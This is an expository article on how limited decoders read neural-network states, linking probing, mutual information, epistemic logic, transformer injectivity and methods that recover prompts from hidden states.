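# Observer-relative indistinguishability and usable information in network representations

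## Background: network states, decoders, information and knowledge

Observer-relative indistinguishability holds when two states of a system differ but an observer, with the means available to it, cannot sort them by a fact of interest. In work on neural networks, the states are lists of numbers that a network computes on the way from input to output, and the observer is usually a second, smaller model that a researcher trains to read those numbers. Usable information is the amount by which a state improves such an observer's predictions. Both ideas matter to interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, because researchers often want to claim that a network knows or represents something, and whether the claim is true can depend on which observer reads the network's states.

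Most of the vocabulary comes from two older fields, information theory and epistemic logic. Information theory measures how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, gives conditions under which a person or a machine knows a fact. The standard forms of both put no limit on how much computation the observer can do.

### States and decoders

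Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector of d numbers. The layers then revise these vectors by addition, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability methods. Each layer has an attention module, which moves material between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which applies the same nonlinear transformation at every position separately. If h(ℓ) stands for the vectors at all positions after layer ℓ, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

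h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

After the final layer, the model turns the vectors into probabilities for the next token. The whole computation from input to output is called a forward pass, and the vector at one layer and one position during that pass is called a state, or representation. The network's weights stay fixed after training, so the same input always produces the same state. A state also depends on other tokens through attention, and in models that predict the next token, these are only tokens at earlier positions.

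A decoder, or probe, is a separate model that predicts a fact from a state while the network stays fixed. In the setup Belinkov (2021) describes in *Probing Classifiers*, an original model f performs a task, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative. A researcher picks another property, such as the part of speech of each word, and assembles inputs x with the correct labels z. Running the inputs through f yields the states fₗ(x) at layer l. The researcher then trains the decoder g to map each state to its label, and normally scores g on held-out examples. Belinkov points out that the score depends on g and the labelled data as well as on f.

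The simplest decoders are linear. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached them to image classifiers and compared them to thermometers at many different locations. They blocked the training signal from flowing back out of the probe, so that taking a measurement could not alter the network. Their probe computes

softmax(Wh + b)

where h is the state, W and b are the probe's own weights, and softmax is a function that converts a list of scores into probabilities. Each possible answer gets a weighted sum of the state's coordinates, and the answer with the highest sum wins. Fitting such a probe is a convex problem, which means that training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. A poor score therefore reflects the states and the data, and not an unlucky training run.

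Multi-layer decoders insert one or more nonlinear steps. Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) uses two of them alongside a linear probe. With the constant terms left out, they are

softmax(W₂ relu(W₁h)) and softmax(W₃ relu(W₂ relu(W₁h)))

where relu replaces negative numbers with zero. That small change lets the decoder draw bent boundaries through the space of states where a linear probe can draw only flat ones.

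Researchers still compare linear and nonlinear decoders. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) trained a linear probe and a nonlinear, multi-layer probe at each layer of modern language models to recover a word's base form ("walk" from "walked") and its inflection, such as plural or past tense. It used the comparison to judge whether a model encodes a property linearly or nonlinearly. This interpretation is open to doubt, because a nonlinear decoder that succeeds may itself have computed the property from other information in the state.

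Low decoding accuracy is also hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues note that it can mean either that the information is absent or that the decoder is too weak to extract it. Telling these apart requires a measure of what a state contains that does not depend on any particular decoder.

### Entropy, cross-entropy and mutual information

Information theory begins with uncertainty. The entropy of a variable X with probabilities p(x) is

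H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

and its unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads three times in four has 0.81 bits, because its results are easier to guess, and a coin with two heads has none.

Cross-entropy brings in a forecaster. If outcomes follow the probabilities p while the forecaster assigns them the probabilities q, the forecaster's average loss is

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x)

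For the coin that lands heads three times in four, a forecaster who gives heads a probability of 3/4 loses 0.81 bits per toss on average, which is the coin's entropy. One who treats the coin as fair loses 1 bit, and one who has the bias backwards loses about 1.6. The entropy is the lowest possible average loss, and only a forecast of the true probabilities achieves it. Cross-entropy is also the usual training loss for decoders, with the label as the outcome and the decoder's output as the forecast.

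Mutual information is the drop in entropy that comes from seeing another variable:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

where H(X | Y) is the entropy that remains in X on average once Y is known. Suppose that a fair coin lands out of sight and a witness reports the result, getting it wrong one time in four. Before the report the uncertainty is 1 bit. Afterwards the side that the witness named has a probability of 3/4, which leaves 0.81 bits, so the report carries 0.19 bits about the coin.

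The losses of the first two forecasters above differ by the same 0.19, and for the same reason. Someone who ignores the witness has to forecast 1/2 when 3/4 was available, which raises their loss by that amount. Mutual information is thus the difference between the lowest loss that anyone, even with unlimited computing power, could reach without Y and the lowest they could reach with it. Computing power doesn't matter because the definition uses the true conditional probabilities, however hard they are to work out. V-usable information is the same difference, but with the forecasters restricted to a chosen set V. Belinkov observes that training a decoder can be seen as estimating the mutual information between the states and the property.

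One theorem about mutual information has had a lot of influence on how people think about layers. Suppose that Z comes from Y alone, with no further access to X, so that the variables form a chain X → Y → Z. The data processing inequality then states that

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

The output of a computation on a variable cannot carry more information about something else than the variable itself does. If the computation is reversible, both carry the same amount.

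Alain and Bengio applied the data processing inequality to networks, treating each layer as a further processing step, and concluded that a forward pass never adds information about the correct label. In a transformer, this holds for the states at all positions of a layer taken together, but a single position can gain information from one layer to the next because attention brings it in from other positions.

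Alain and Bengio were puzzled because their measurements seemed to show the opposite. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the linear probe's error on validation images fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block of layers. Part of that fall may be an artefact of pooling each channel over the whole image before probing, which gave the probe three numbers at the input and 2,048 at the end. In a smaller, cleaner experiment, they attached probes to an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, and the error still fell from 8% to 2% across its random layers. By the theorem, those layers could not add information about the digits. They had only rearranged the existing information into a form that a linear probe could use.

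Alain and Bengio give the example of a photograph of a lion on the savannah, shown as a picture and as hexadecimal code. The code contains more information than the picture, but a person deciding whether to run can use only the picture. Mutual information does not measure this difference in usability.

### Knowledge in distributed systems

Computer scientists faced a related problem when reasoning about machines that exchange messages. It is natural to say that a sender "knows" a packet has arrived once it receives the acknowledgement. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, defined this use of "knows" precisely, and their definition became a standard one.

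A run is a complete description of one execution of the system from start to finish, and a point is a moment within a run. Halpern and Moses identify the system with the set R of all its possible runs, which supplies the run space: the situations that count as possible. At each point every processor has a view, which might be its current local state. Two points are indistinguishable to a processor if it has the same view at both. The definition is then short:

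a processor knows p at a point if and only if p holds at every point in R where the processor has the same view.

Knowledge in this sense implies truth, because the actual point is always among those that the condition covers.

*Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, illustrates the definition with a system that picks a hidden bit h, which is 0 or 1. The system always emits a signal r, then emits a second signal s only if h is 1, and emits nothing after that. Agent A can observe only r, and agent B only s. A's observations are the same in both possible runs, so A does not know h. B observes s if h is 1 and nothing if h is 0, so B knows h in both runs. A therefore knows that B knows h, even though A does not know h itself.

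If the channel sometimes loses a message, there is a third run, in which h is 1 but s never arrives. In the silent run with h equal to 0, B observes the same things as before but no longer knows the bit, because silence is now compatible with both values. B's knowledge has changed without any change in its internal state. Enlarging the run space in this way can remove knowledge of such a fact but never create it. Halpern and Moses remark that any fact true in every run counts as known, even to a processor whose view never changes.

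The result depends just as much on what the view includes. Halpern and Moses consider the processor's complete history, its current local state, the contents of its memory and the position of its program counter. The complete history draws the finest distinctions and so yields at least as much knowledge of such facts as any other choice. If the view is only the current state, a processor can forget, because two different histories may lead to the same state and the processor then cannot tell which of them occurred. Halpern and Moses think that the question of what it means for a processor to know a fact has no unique correct answer, and that the choice of view should depend on the application.

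The definition carries over to neural networks with little change. A run is one input passing through the network, the run space is the set of inputs that count as possible, and the local state is the state at a given layer and position. On a given input, the network has exact-state knowledge of a fact if the fact holds for every input in the run space that produces the same local state. As before, the run space and the local state both have to be chosen. The run space could be every possible string of tokens or only the sentences in some test set, and the local state could be one vector or all the vectors at a layer. The choice of local state can change which facts the network has knowledge of, because the vectors at two positions may together determine whether a fact holds when neither does alone. Halpern and Moses call this distributed knowledge. If the network is injective, different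 inputs never produce the same state.

Knowledge of this kind is stricter than mutual information, because mutual information is an average over runs, weighted by their probability, while knowledge allows no exceptions. If the fact is true for all but one in a million of the inputs that produce a given state, the state is strong evidence for the fact but does not give knowledge of it. The two notions coincide when the state determines the fact in every run, because the fact then has no remaining entropy given the state, and the mutual information equals the fact's full entropy.

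They also don't account for the computation needed to obtain knowledge. Halpern and Moses acknowledge that their definition ascribes knowledge to a processor regardless of its computing power and without requiring it to do any computation to obtain that knowledge. The best-known consequence of definitions of this type, which Halpern and Pucella discuss in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, is that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. One case they mention where this causes trouble is an attacker on a security system who cannot factor large numbers. If the attacker sees the product of two large primes, only one pair of primes is compatible with it, so by the definition the attacker knows the primes, even though finding them might take impractically long.

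### An example with two inputs

A much smaller case has the same structure. Let a and b be independent inputs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The state is the pair (a, b), and the fact of interest is "a equals b".

The run space has four members, each with probability 1/4. The fact that a equals b is true for (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), and false for (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). Each run has a different state, so the state determines whether the fact is true. By the standard definition, a system in one of these states therefore knows whether a equals b. The mutual information between the state and the fact is 1 bit, which is the fact's full entropy.

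Both verdicts depend on counting (+1, +1) and (+1, −1) as different states. The standard definition counts them as different because their numbers don't match, regardless of whether anything could act on the difference. A decoder with limited abilities, or the network's own later layers, might be able to use some differences between states but not others. This raises the question of whose standard should determine whether two states count as the same.

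## Why exact states make a network know everything its input determines

Under the standard definition, two states are the same only if all their numbers match, so what a network knows depends on how often different inputs produce identical states. Several of a transformer's operations merge vectors, which could make this happen. For example, layer normalisation, a common form of the rescaling step, subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates, so adding 1 to every coordinate leaves the result unchanged.

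Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that identical states almost never occur in decoder-only transformers. (The name refers to models that predict each token from the earlier ones, and has nothing to do with decoders in the sense of probes.) Let θ stand for all the network's weights and r(s; θ) for the state at the last token of a prompt s after the final layer. Suppose that the initial weights come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and that training runs for T steps of gradient descent, with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then with probability one

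r(s; θ_T) ≠ r(s′; θ_T) for all prompts s ≠ s′ of at most K tokens.

T can be any finite number, including zero, so the result also holds for an untrained network. The theorem is about the last position because only that position has access to the whole prompt.

### The proof

The proof fixes two prompts and lets the weights vary. Let

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

be the squared distance between their states. The prompts collide for exactly those weights where h is zero.

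Nikolaou and colleagues first show that h is real-analytic, which means that around every point it equals a convergent power series. Matrix products, exponentials, softmax and smooth activation functions such as GELU are all real-analytic, and so is any function built by adding, multiplying or composing them. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, just as a curve in a plane has no area. Weights drawn from a density fall in such a set with probability zero.

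For example, suppose a network has a single weight θ and maps two different inputs a and b to the states θa and θb. The squared difference between the states is h(θ) = θ²(a − b)², which is zero only at θ = 0. With relu, which is not analytic, the states are relu(θa) and relu(θb). If a and b are positive, both states are zero for every negative θ, so they collide for half of all possible weights.

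The proof must still show that h is not zero everywhere, which takes only one choice of weights that gives the two prompts different last states. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, Nikolaou and colleagues set the attention and MLP weights to zero. The layers then add nothing, so the last state is a token vector plus a position vector, and these vectors can be chosen so that the two last states differ. If the prompts differ only at earlier positions, one attention head in the first layer can make the last position attend almost entirely to the first position where they differ and copy over a vector that depends on the token there. Since the vocabulary and the context length are finite, there are finitely many pairs of prompts, and a union of finitely many sets of measure zero has measure zero.

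Training could undo this by moving many different weights onto the collision set. In the one-weight network with loss θ²/2, a gradient step of size 1 sends every θ to 0, while a smaller step η multiplies θ by 1 − η. For transformers, Nikolaou and colleagues use the determinant of the update's Jacobian, which measures how much a step stretches or shrinks volume near a given point. This determinant is also analytic, and they calculate that it is positive at all-zero weights, so it is zero only on a set of measure zero. The weights therefore still have a density after each step, and the argument about random weights applies again. The argument does not extend to the limit of infinitely many steps. In the one-weight example, smaller steps never take a nonzero θ to 0, but its limit is 0.

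### Rounding and the search for collisions

Real models don't meet all the conditions. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extended the result to individual layers and to an idealised form of the Adam optimiser, but its theorem doesn't cover ReLU, gradient clipping or low-precision training. The most basic departure is that computers round real numbers, which can make two different states equal.

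Some very long prompts must share a state. A state in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, consists of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, so it can take at most 2^65,536 values. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, or 17 bits per token, so beyond roughly 3,900 tokens there are more possible prompts than possible states. The model accepts prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. But nearly all token strings of that length are gibberish, so this need not affect ordinary text.

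For ordinary text, the evidence comes from tests. Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, computer code and other sources, and compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion pairs, in six models. No two states were less than 10⁻⁶ apart, the threshold for counting them as a collision. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 at the end. The distances grow with depth at least partly because the vectors themselves get longer. When von Strauss divided such distances by the average length of the states, they stayed roughly stable from layer to layer.

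A random sample could easily miss the hardest cases, so Nikolaou and colleagues also took the ten prompts whose states were closest together and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. For Gemma3-1B, a small Google model, this gave about 343 billion pairs, again with no collisions. These pairs cover only a tiny part of the space of prompts, but the result suggests that near-misses are unlikely to become collisions.

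Von Strauss proved that all states stay distinct if each moves by less than m/2, where m is the distance between the closest two. Rounding each of d coordinates to a grid with spacing δ moves a state by at most √d · δ/2, so no states merge if δ is below m/√d. A wider spacing may merge some states.

Von Strauss also used 100,000 texts in experiments on Llama and Qwen models, and found no collisions when storing the states at 8 bits per number. At 4 bits, which leaves about 16 levels per coordinate, 1,713 pairs collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. The grid had to cover the largest activation in each layer, so a few extreme values may have made it coarser than necessary. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions at 4 bits, but they rounded the weights rather than the states, and a network with coarse weights can still compute finely graded states.

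### What the network then knows

Suppose the run space is all prompts of at most K tokens, and the local state is the last-token state after the final layer. Under the exact-state definition, the network knows a fact on a prompt s exactly when the fact holds for every prompt that produces the same state as s. By the theorem, s is the only such prompt, so the network knows every truth that its prompt determines.

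This is more knowledge than anyone would want to attribute to a network. The network knows whether its prompt has an even number of tokens. If the prompt contains the product of two large primes, the network knows the primes, like the attacker in Halpern and Pucella's example. If the prompt is a computer program, the network knows whether the program halts. None of this requires training. The theorem needs vectors of at least four numbers and one attention head per layer, so any network of that size with random weights knows as much about its prompt as the best existing model.

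The same conclusion holds for mutual information. For any distribution over prompts, the mutual information between the state and a fact that the prompt determines equals the fact's full entropy. Pimentel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about BERT, an earlier language model, in 2020. Sutter and colleagues rely on injectivity in a theorem about alignment maps, which are functions that translate a network's states into the variables of a hypothesised algorithm.

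Choosing a different run space does little to change this result. Adding runs can normally remove knowledge, but adding prompts, up to the length limit, cannot remove any of this knowledge, because each new prompt has its own new state. On real hardware, the run space has to leave out prompts whose states become identical through rounding. Nikolaou and colleagues found by measurement that the 100,000 prompts they compared all had distinct states.

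The choice of local state matters more. The state at an earlier position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so halfway through a sentence the network knows everything about the first half and, unless the run space restricts how sentences can continue, nothing about the second. Using the output as the local state does not remove the problem, though. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof that the full list of next-token probabilities also identifies the prompt, with the same caveat about finite precision. A single generated token cannot identify the prompt, since there are far more prompts than tokens.

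A network with exact states still does not know facts about the world that its prompt leaves open. Suppose the prompt is "It is raining in Paris". The prompt determines that it contains those words, but not whether they are true. If the run space includes one run with this prompt in which it is raining and another in which it is sunny, both produce the same state, so the network does not know whether it is raining. By the data processing inequality, the state carries no more information about the weather than the prompt does, and because the map from prompts to states is injective, it carries no less.

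This account of knowledge is awkward for general facts that models learn in training. If Canberra is the capital of Australia in every run, then even an untrained network knows it, because a fact that is true in every run counts as known to every observer. A more sensible run space would include worlds where Australia has a different capital and where the training data, and hence the weights, also differ. The theorem compares prompts under one fixed set of weights, so it does not establish whether a network's state would differ between those worlds.

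### Existence and recovery

Even when a state belongs to only one prompt, we may not be able to work out which one. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) accepts that all language models are invertible if the inputs are restricted to token sequences, but it reserves the word "invertible" for models whose inverse can be found in practice.

Nikolaou and colleagues recover the prompt with an algorithm called SIPIT, which uses the states at every position of a layer. The first state depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries tokens one by one until the network reproduces that state. Once the first token is known, the second state depends only on the second token, and the search repeats. SIPIT uses gradients to help put likely tokens first. For a 20-token prompt in GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, it needs at most about a million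 attempts, or 20 times the size of the vocabulary. Running every possible prompt through the network and comparing the results would take some 10⁹⁴ attempts. SIPIT also tolerates errors in the states if they are smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidate states.

SIPIT exactly recovered 100 out of 100 such prompts from GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds each on average. Trying the tokens in random order also worked, but took over an hour. Both methods need a copy of the network and the states at all positions. Nikolaou and colleagues know of no efficient way to recover the prompt from the last state alone, even though that state identifies it.

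Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, attacked the same problem with a different search. They also used GPT-2 Small and its final-layer states at all positions, but limited the prompts to 10 tokens of web text. For each position, their method adjusts an artificial token vector by gradient descent until the network produces nearly the right state. It then tests the real tokens closest to that vector and commits to one. They varied how long the search could run and how many tokens it could test:

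| Setting | Steps per token | Maximum candidates | Prompts tested | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 600 | 100 | 100 | 35.0% |
| Baseline | 1,000 | 2,000 | 450 | 66.9% |
| High accuracy | 2,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 97.5% |

Słowikowski and Majewski attribute most of the improvement from 66.9% to 97.5% to the larger number of candidates, although the number of steps also doubled. On a shared set of 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered every prompt at 0.65 seconds per token, compared with about 31 seconds for the high-accuracy setting. All of these searches use states from the same network, and by the theorem each set of states identifies its prompt, so the success rates differ because of the search methods.

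The tokens the search most often got wrong were very common ones such as "the", "and" and "of", whose vectors lie close to many others. The search recovered names, digits and technical terms almost perfectly. So even for a single observer, some facts about the prompt are much easier to recover than others.

Without the states at earlier positions, recovery is much worse. *Rep2Text* (Zhao, He et al., 2025) trained a small network to convert a last-token state into input for a second language model, which then guesses the original text. For 16-token passages from Wikipedia, this method recovered roughly half the tokens. With Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap score fell from about 0.60 for 8-token passages to 0.36 for 64-token ones, although the method recovered the general topic better than the wording. For example, it reconstructed a passage about submissions to the 37th Academy Awards as one about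 the 80th. In exact arithmetic, a state identifies a 64-token prompt as surely as an 8-token one, so the decline reflects what the decoder can extract.

Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured recovery in nine image classifiers, where the theorem about prompts does not apply. A convolutional layer reads its input in small patches. For each layer, they took one patch from each of 40,000 images, passed it through the layer and trained a linear decoder to reconstruct the patch from the output. They scored the decoder on 8,000 other images by the share of the patches' variance it reproduced. Among layers whose filters cover more than one pixel, the share was close to 100% for the first layer in seven of the nine networks, but only 10% to 40% for the last. Some of the information may have been lost, because many layers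 output fewer numbers than the patch contains. But larger decoders kept recovering more from those layers, so the scores are only lower bounds on what can be recovered.

They also compared trained layers with random ones. Across these classifiers and four versions trained on smaller images, the random layers' outputs allowed slightly better reconstruction on average in 10 of 13 cases. If recoverable input counted as knowledge, training would usually have made these layers know less.

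Spiridonov and colleagues ran into a problem with exact states when they checked their score against mutual information. They used black-and-white patches of 3 × 3 pixels, which have only 512 possible values, so that they could calculate the information exactly. They treated any noiseless, real-valued encoding of these patches as injective. Such an encoding leaves no uncertainty about the patch, so all encodings have the same mutual information. They had to add random noise to the outputs to get different values for different encodings. The ranking by recoverability then correlated with the ranking by information at 0.97 for the best possible decoder and 0.85 for a linear one.

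## What a limited decoder cannot tell apart, and what it can then know

For any two different states, some linear decoder can tell them apart. Counting two states as the same when no linear decoder can separate them therefore does not limit exact-state knowledge.

### Sorting two states and sorting many

Let h and h′ be different states, and give a linear decoder the weights w = h − h′. Then

w·h − w·h′ = ‖h − h′‖² > 0

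so h gets the higher score, and a threshold halfway between the two scores puts the states on opposite sides. In exact arithmetic, this works however close the states are.

Linear decoders can also handle many states at once. A linear decoder with a constant term, or affine classifier, answers "yes" when w·h + b is positive. Take d + 1 states in d dimensions that are affinely independent, which means that none of them lies in the flat space running through the others. In a plane, these would be three points that are not on one line. To give each state hᵢ a score yᵢ of +1 or −1, the decoder's weights must satisfy

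w·hᵢ + b = yᵢ for i = 0, …, d

Fitting a linear probe with d weights and a bias to d + 1 labeled states means solving d + 1 linear equations in d + 1 unknowns. If the states are affinely independent, a solution exists for every choice of labels. A linear probe on the 4,096-dimensional states of Llama-3.1-8B can therefore fit any labels on 4,097 affinely independent states, even labels from coin flips, which is why researchers also test decoders on random labels.

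The example with two inputs has d = 2 and four states, one more than this argument allows. Suppose that a linear threshold did sort the states by whether a equals b. Its scores on the two equal states, (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), add up to

(w₁ + w₂ + b) + (−w₁ − w₂ + b) = 2b

and its scores on the two unequal states also add up to

(w₁ − w₂ + b) + (−w₁ + w₂ + b) = 2b

In these formulas, b is the decoder's constant term, not the input. If the decoder answers "yes" on both equal states, the first sum is positive. If it answers "no" on both unequal states, the second sum is zero or negative. But the two sums are equal, so no linear threshold can give both sets of answers. Swapping "yes" and "no" leads to the same contradiction.

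The same reasoning shows that any d + 2 states in d dimensions have at least one labelling that no linear threshold can produce. Most labellings may still be possible. Of the 16 ways to label the four states in the example, only "a equals b" and its opposite cannot be produced this way. Thomas Cover's counting theorem gives the share of labellings that are linearly separable when the states are in general position, meaning that no d + 1 of them lie in one flat space of dimension d − 1. With 2(d + 1) states, the share is exactly half, and it drops quickly as more states are added. For Llama, the share reaches half at 8,194 states.

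A slightly stronger decoder, with one hidden layer, can classify all four states by whether their inputs match, because relu(a + b) + relu(−a − b) equals 2 if they match and 0 if they don't. A linear decoder can distinguish any two of the states, but it can't classify all four this way.

### Three meanings of "indistinguishable"

"Indistinguishable" can describe pairs of states, sets of states, or probability distributions over states. These three senses lead to different answers even in the small example.

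Under a fixed decoder g, two states count as the same if g gives the same output on both. This divides the states into groups, and Halpern and Moses's definition of knowledge then applies with g's output as the view. Suppose a and b are each +1 or −1, and g outputs "yes" only when a + b is greater than 1. Only (+1, +1) produces "yes", so an observer who sees only g's output then knows that a equals b. The other three states produce "no", and they include both equal and unequal inputs, so the observer doesn't know whether a equals b. If the observer may instead use every linear decoder, and two states count as the same only when each decoder gives the same output on both, then every state is distinguishable from the others.

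For sets, a family V of decoders can sort the states in the run space by a fact if at least one decoder in V answers correctly on every state. V can fail to do this even when its decoders can separate every pair of states. In the example, linear decoders can separate any two of the four states, and if any one state is removed, they can label the remaining three in every possible way. They fail only on all four together. Enlarging the run space can therefore make a fact unsortable but never sortable, while enlarging V has the opposite effect.

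Sorting is an all-or-nothing standard. The decoder g gets three of the four states right, which is the best that a linear threshold can do, and yet it counts as a failure. (Measured in bits, a linear probe does worse still, with no usable information at all.)

For distributions, let D₁ be the distribution of states when the fact holds and D₀ the distribution when it doesn't. The advantage of a decoder g is

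Adv(g) = |Pr[g(h) = yes, h from D₁] − Pr[g(h) = yes, h from D₀]|

and V cannot distinguish the distributions, to within ε, if no decoder in V has an advantage above ε. In the example, g answers "yes" on half of the equal states and on none of the unequal ones, an advantage of 1/2. So linear thresholds can distinguish the two distributions even though they cannot sort the states. A decoder that reads only one of the two numbers has no advantage, because each number is +1 half the time whether or not the inputs match. The one-time pad, a classic method of encryption, hides a message in this way. If a is a random key and b is the encrypted bit, b alone reveals nothing about whether the two agree, and that agreement is the message.

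Cryptographers rely mostly on the distributional sense. Goldreich and Petrank (1997), in *Quantifying Knowledge Complexity*, list three standards for calling two families of distributions similar. The strictest is that they are identical. A weaker one is that they are statistically close, which means the gap between them is negligible. A negligible gap eventually falls below 1/nᶜ for every constant c as the input length n grows, so 2⁻ⁿ is negligible but 1/n¹⁰ is not. The weakest, computational indistinguishability, requires only that no randomised polynomial-time test can tell the distributions apart with more than a negligible advantage.

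Two distributions can be computationally indistinguishable even if they have no outcomes in common. In public-key encryption, no ciphertext under a given key can encrypt both "yes" and "no", because the owner of the private key could not decrypt it. An observer with unlimited computing power could therefore tell encryptions of "yes" from encryptions of "no" every time, but if the scheme is secure, no efficient observer does noticeably better than guessing.

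The amount of information in a message can also differ from its computational benefit. In one of Goldreich and Petrank's examples, Alice has unlimited computing power, and Bob can run only efficient randomised algorithms. If Alice sends Bob n random bits, he receives n bits of information but no computational benefit, because he could have generated random bits himself. If she sends him the prime factors of a large number he already has, he receives no information, since the number determines its factors, but he can now do things he could not do before. In one of their intermediate cases, Alice repeatedly tells Bob the last bit of a square root modulo the number, for inputs of his choice. Each answer helps him only a little, but he can factor the number once he has as many answers as it has binary digits.

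These definitions don't transfer directly to a trained network. "Polynomial" and "negligible" describe how quantities change as n increases, but a trained network has a fixed size. Also, a large enough lookup table could sort any finite set of distinct states. A claim that a decoder cannot distinguish two sets of network states therefore has to specify a family V and a number ε.

### When closeness replaces sameness

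Another way to model limited precision is to count two states as the same if they lie within a fixed distance of each other. The resulting relation need not be transitive. *Tolerance Relations and Quantization* (2021) gives an example from Mathematica. Adding a tiny amount to a number a gives b, and adding it again gives c. The program treats a and b as equal, and b and c as equal, but a and c as different. A tolerance relation is any relation that holds between everything and itself, and holds in both directions whenever it holds in one, whether or not it is transitive.

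Without transitivity, positive introspection fails. This is the standard rule of epistemic logic that whoever knows p also knows that they know p. Suppose that three states lie on a line at 0, 0.6 and 1.2, that a decoder cannot tell apart states within a tolerance of 1, and that p is true at 0 and 0.6 but false at 1.2. At 0, the decoder knows p because it can rule out 1.2. At 0.6, it cannot rule out 1.2, so it does not know p. Since the decoder at 0 cannot rule out being at 0.6, it does not know that it knows p.

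An observer at 0 can rule out 1.2 but not 0.6. Since p is true at both 0 and 0.6, the observer knows p. An observer at 0.6 cannot rule out 1.2, where p is false, so it does not know p. Because the observer at 0 cannot rule out 0.6, it does not know that it knows p.

The corresponding rule for ignorance, that an observer who doesn't know p knows that it doesn't, fails too. At 0.6 the observer doesn't know p, but it cannot rule out being at 0, where it would know p, so it doesn't know that it doesn't know p. Knowledge still implies truth, because every state is within the tolerance of itself. Each extra "knows that" requires p to be true one step further along the chain of neighbours. If the relation is transitive, every state reachable in two steps is also reachable in one, so an observer who knows p also knows that it knows p.

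Kawamoto (2019), in *Statistical Epistemic Logic*, builds this kind of tolerance into a logic for observers who draw samples. Each possible world is a probability distribution, and an observer cannot distinguish world w from world w′ if a measure of the difference between their observable data is at most ε. A smaller ε stands for a more capable observer, for example one with more samples. One of Kawamoto's examples compares a fair coin with a coin that lands heads 40% of the time. By Pearson's χ² divergence, which Kawamoto uses for statistical tests, the difference is

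(0.4 − 0.5)²/0.5 + (0.6 − 0.5)²/0.5 = 0.04

The test statistic is this number times the number of flips, so a run with exactly 40% heads becomes significant at the usual 5% level after roughly 100 flips.

Kawamoto shows that positive introspection depends on how capable the observer is. With ε = 0, only identical distributions are indistinguishable, and the rule holds. With ε = 0.05 and a third coin that lands heads 30% of the time, the relation is not transitive. The divergence is 0.04 from the fair coin to the 40% coin and about 0.042 from the 40% coin to the 30% coin, both below ε, but it is 0.16 from the fair coin to the 30% coin. The relation may not be symmetric either. The divergence from the 40% coin back to the fair coin is about 0.042, so a threshold of 0.041 would make the two coins indistinguishable in one direction only.

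Halpern (2018), in *Intransitivity and Vagueness*, argues that the problem comes from confusing what an observer perceives with what it reports. He imagines a robot that tastes coffee with a sensor whose reading goes up by one for every 10 grains of sugar, give or take an error of less than 4 grains. Because of the error, the robot reports two cups as equally sweet if their readings differ by at most one. These reports are intransitive, since readings of 0 and 1 count as equal, and so do 1 and 2, but not 0 and 2. The relation "has the same reading" is still transitive, and Halpern bases knowledge on it. This relation compares particular tastings by the robot in particular conditions rather than amounts of sugar, because the same cup can produce different readings at different times.

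For network states, this means returning to one fixed decoder and treating its output as the view. Rounding to a grid does the same. If the cells have width 1 and start at 0, the states at 0 and 0.6 fall into one cell and the state at 1.2 falls into the next, so the observer at 0 knows p and knows that it does. The drawback is that 0.99 and 1.01 now count as different, even though they are closer together than 0 and 0.99, which count as the same.

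Another option is to include every state that a chain of neighbours can reach. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability in a Logic of Awareness* (2025) combines two relations, one for worlds that an agent cannot distinguish using its information and one for worlds that it cannot distinguish because of its limited awareness. An agent explicitly knows a fact if it is aware of the fact and the fact is true in every world that any chain of the two relations can reach. This restores transitivity, but the agent knows less. In the example with three states, the chain connects all of them, so the observer does not know p in any of them.

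If a test has an advantage of at most ε between the first and second distributions and at most ε between the second and third, it has an advantage of at most 2ε between the first and third. Computational indistinguishability is transitive because it requires the advantage to be negligible as n grows, and twice a negligible function is still negligible. A fixed network has no growing n, so only the version with a fixed ε is available. That version need not be transitive, because the advantage between the first and third distributions can exceed ε.

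### Algorithmic knowledge

All these relations still leave the observer knowing every consequence of what it knows. Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, took a different approach in 1994. They keep the standard operator K, which they call implicit knowledge, and add a second operator X for what an agent can compute. The agent's local state becomes a pair (A, ℓ), where A is an algorithm and ℓ is the rest of the state, which they call the local data. Given a fact φ and the data ℓ, the algorithm always stops and outputs "Yes", "No" or "?". Then

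Xφ is true if and only if A(φ, ℓ) = "Yes".

"No" means that the agent does not know φ, which is different from knowing that φ is false. "?" means that the algorithm could not determine whether the agent knows φ.

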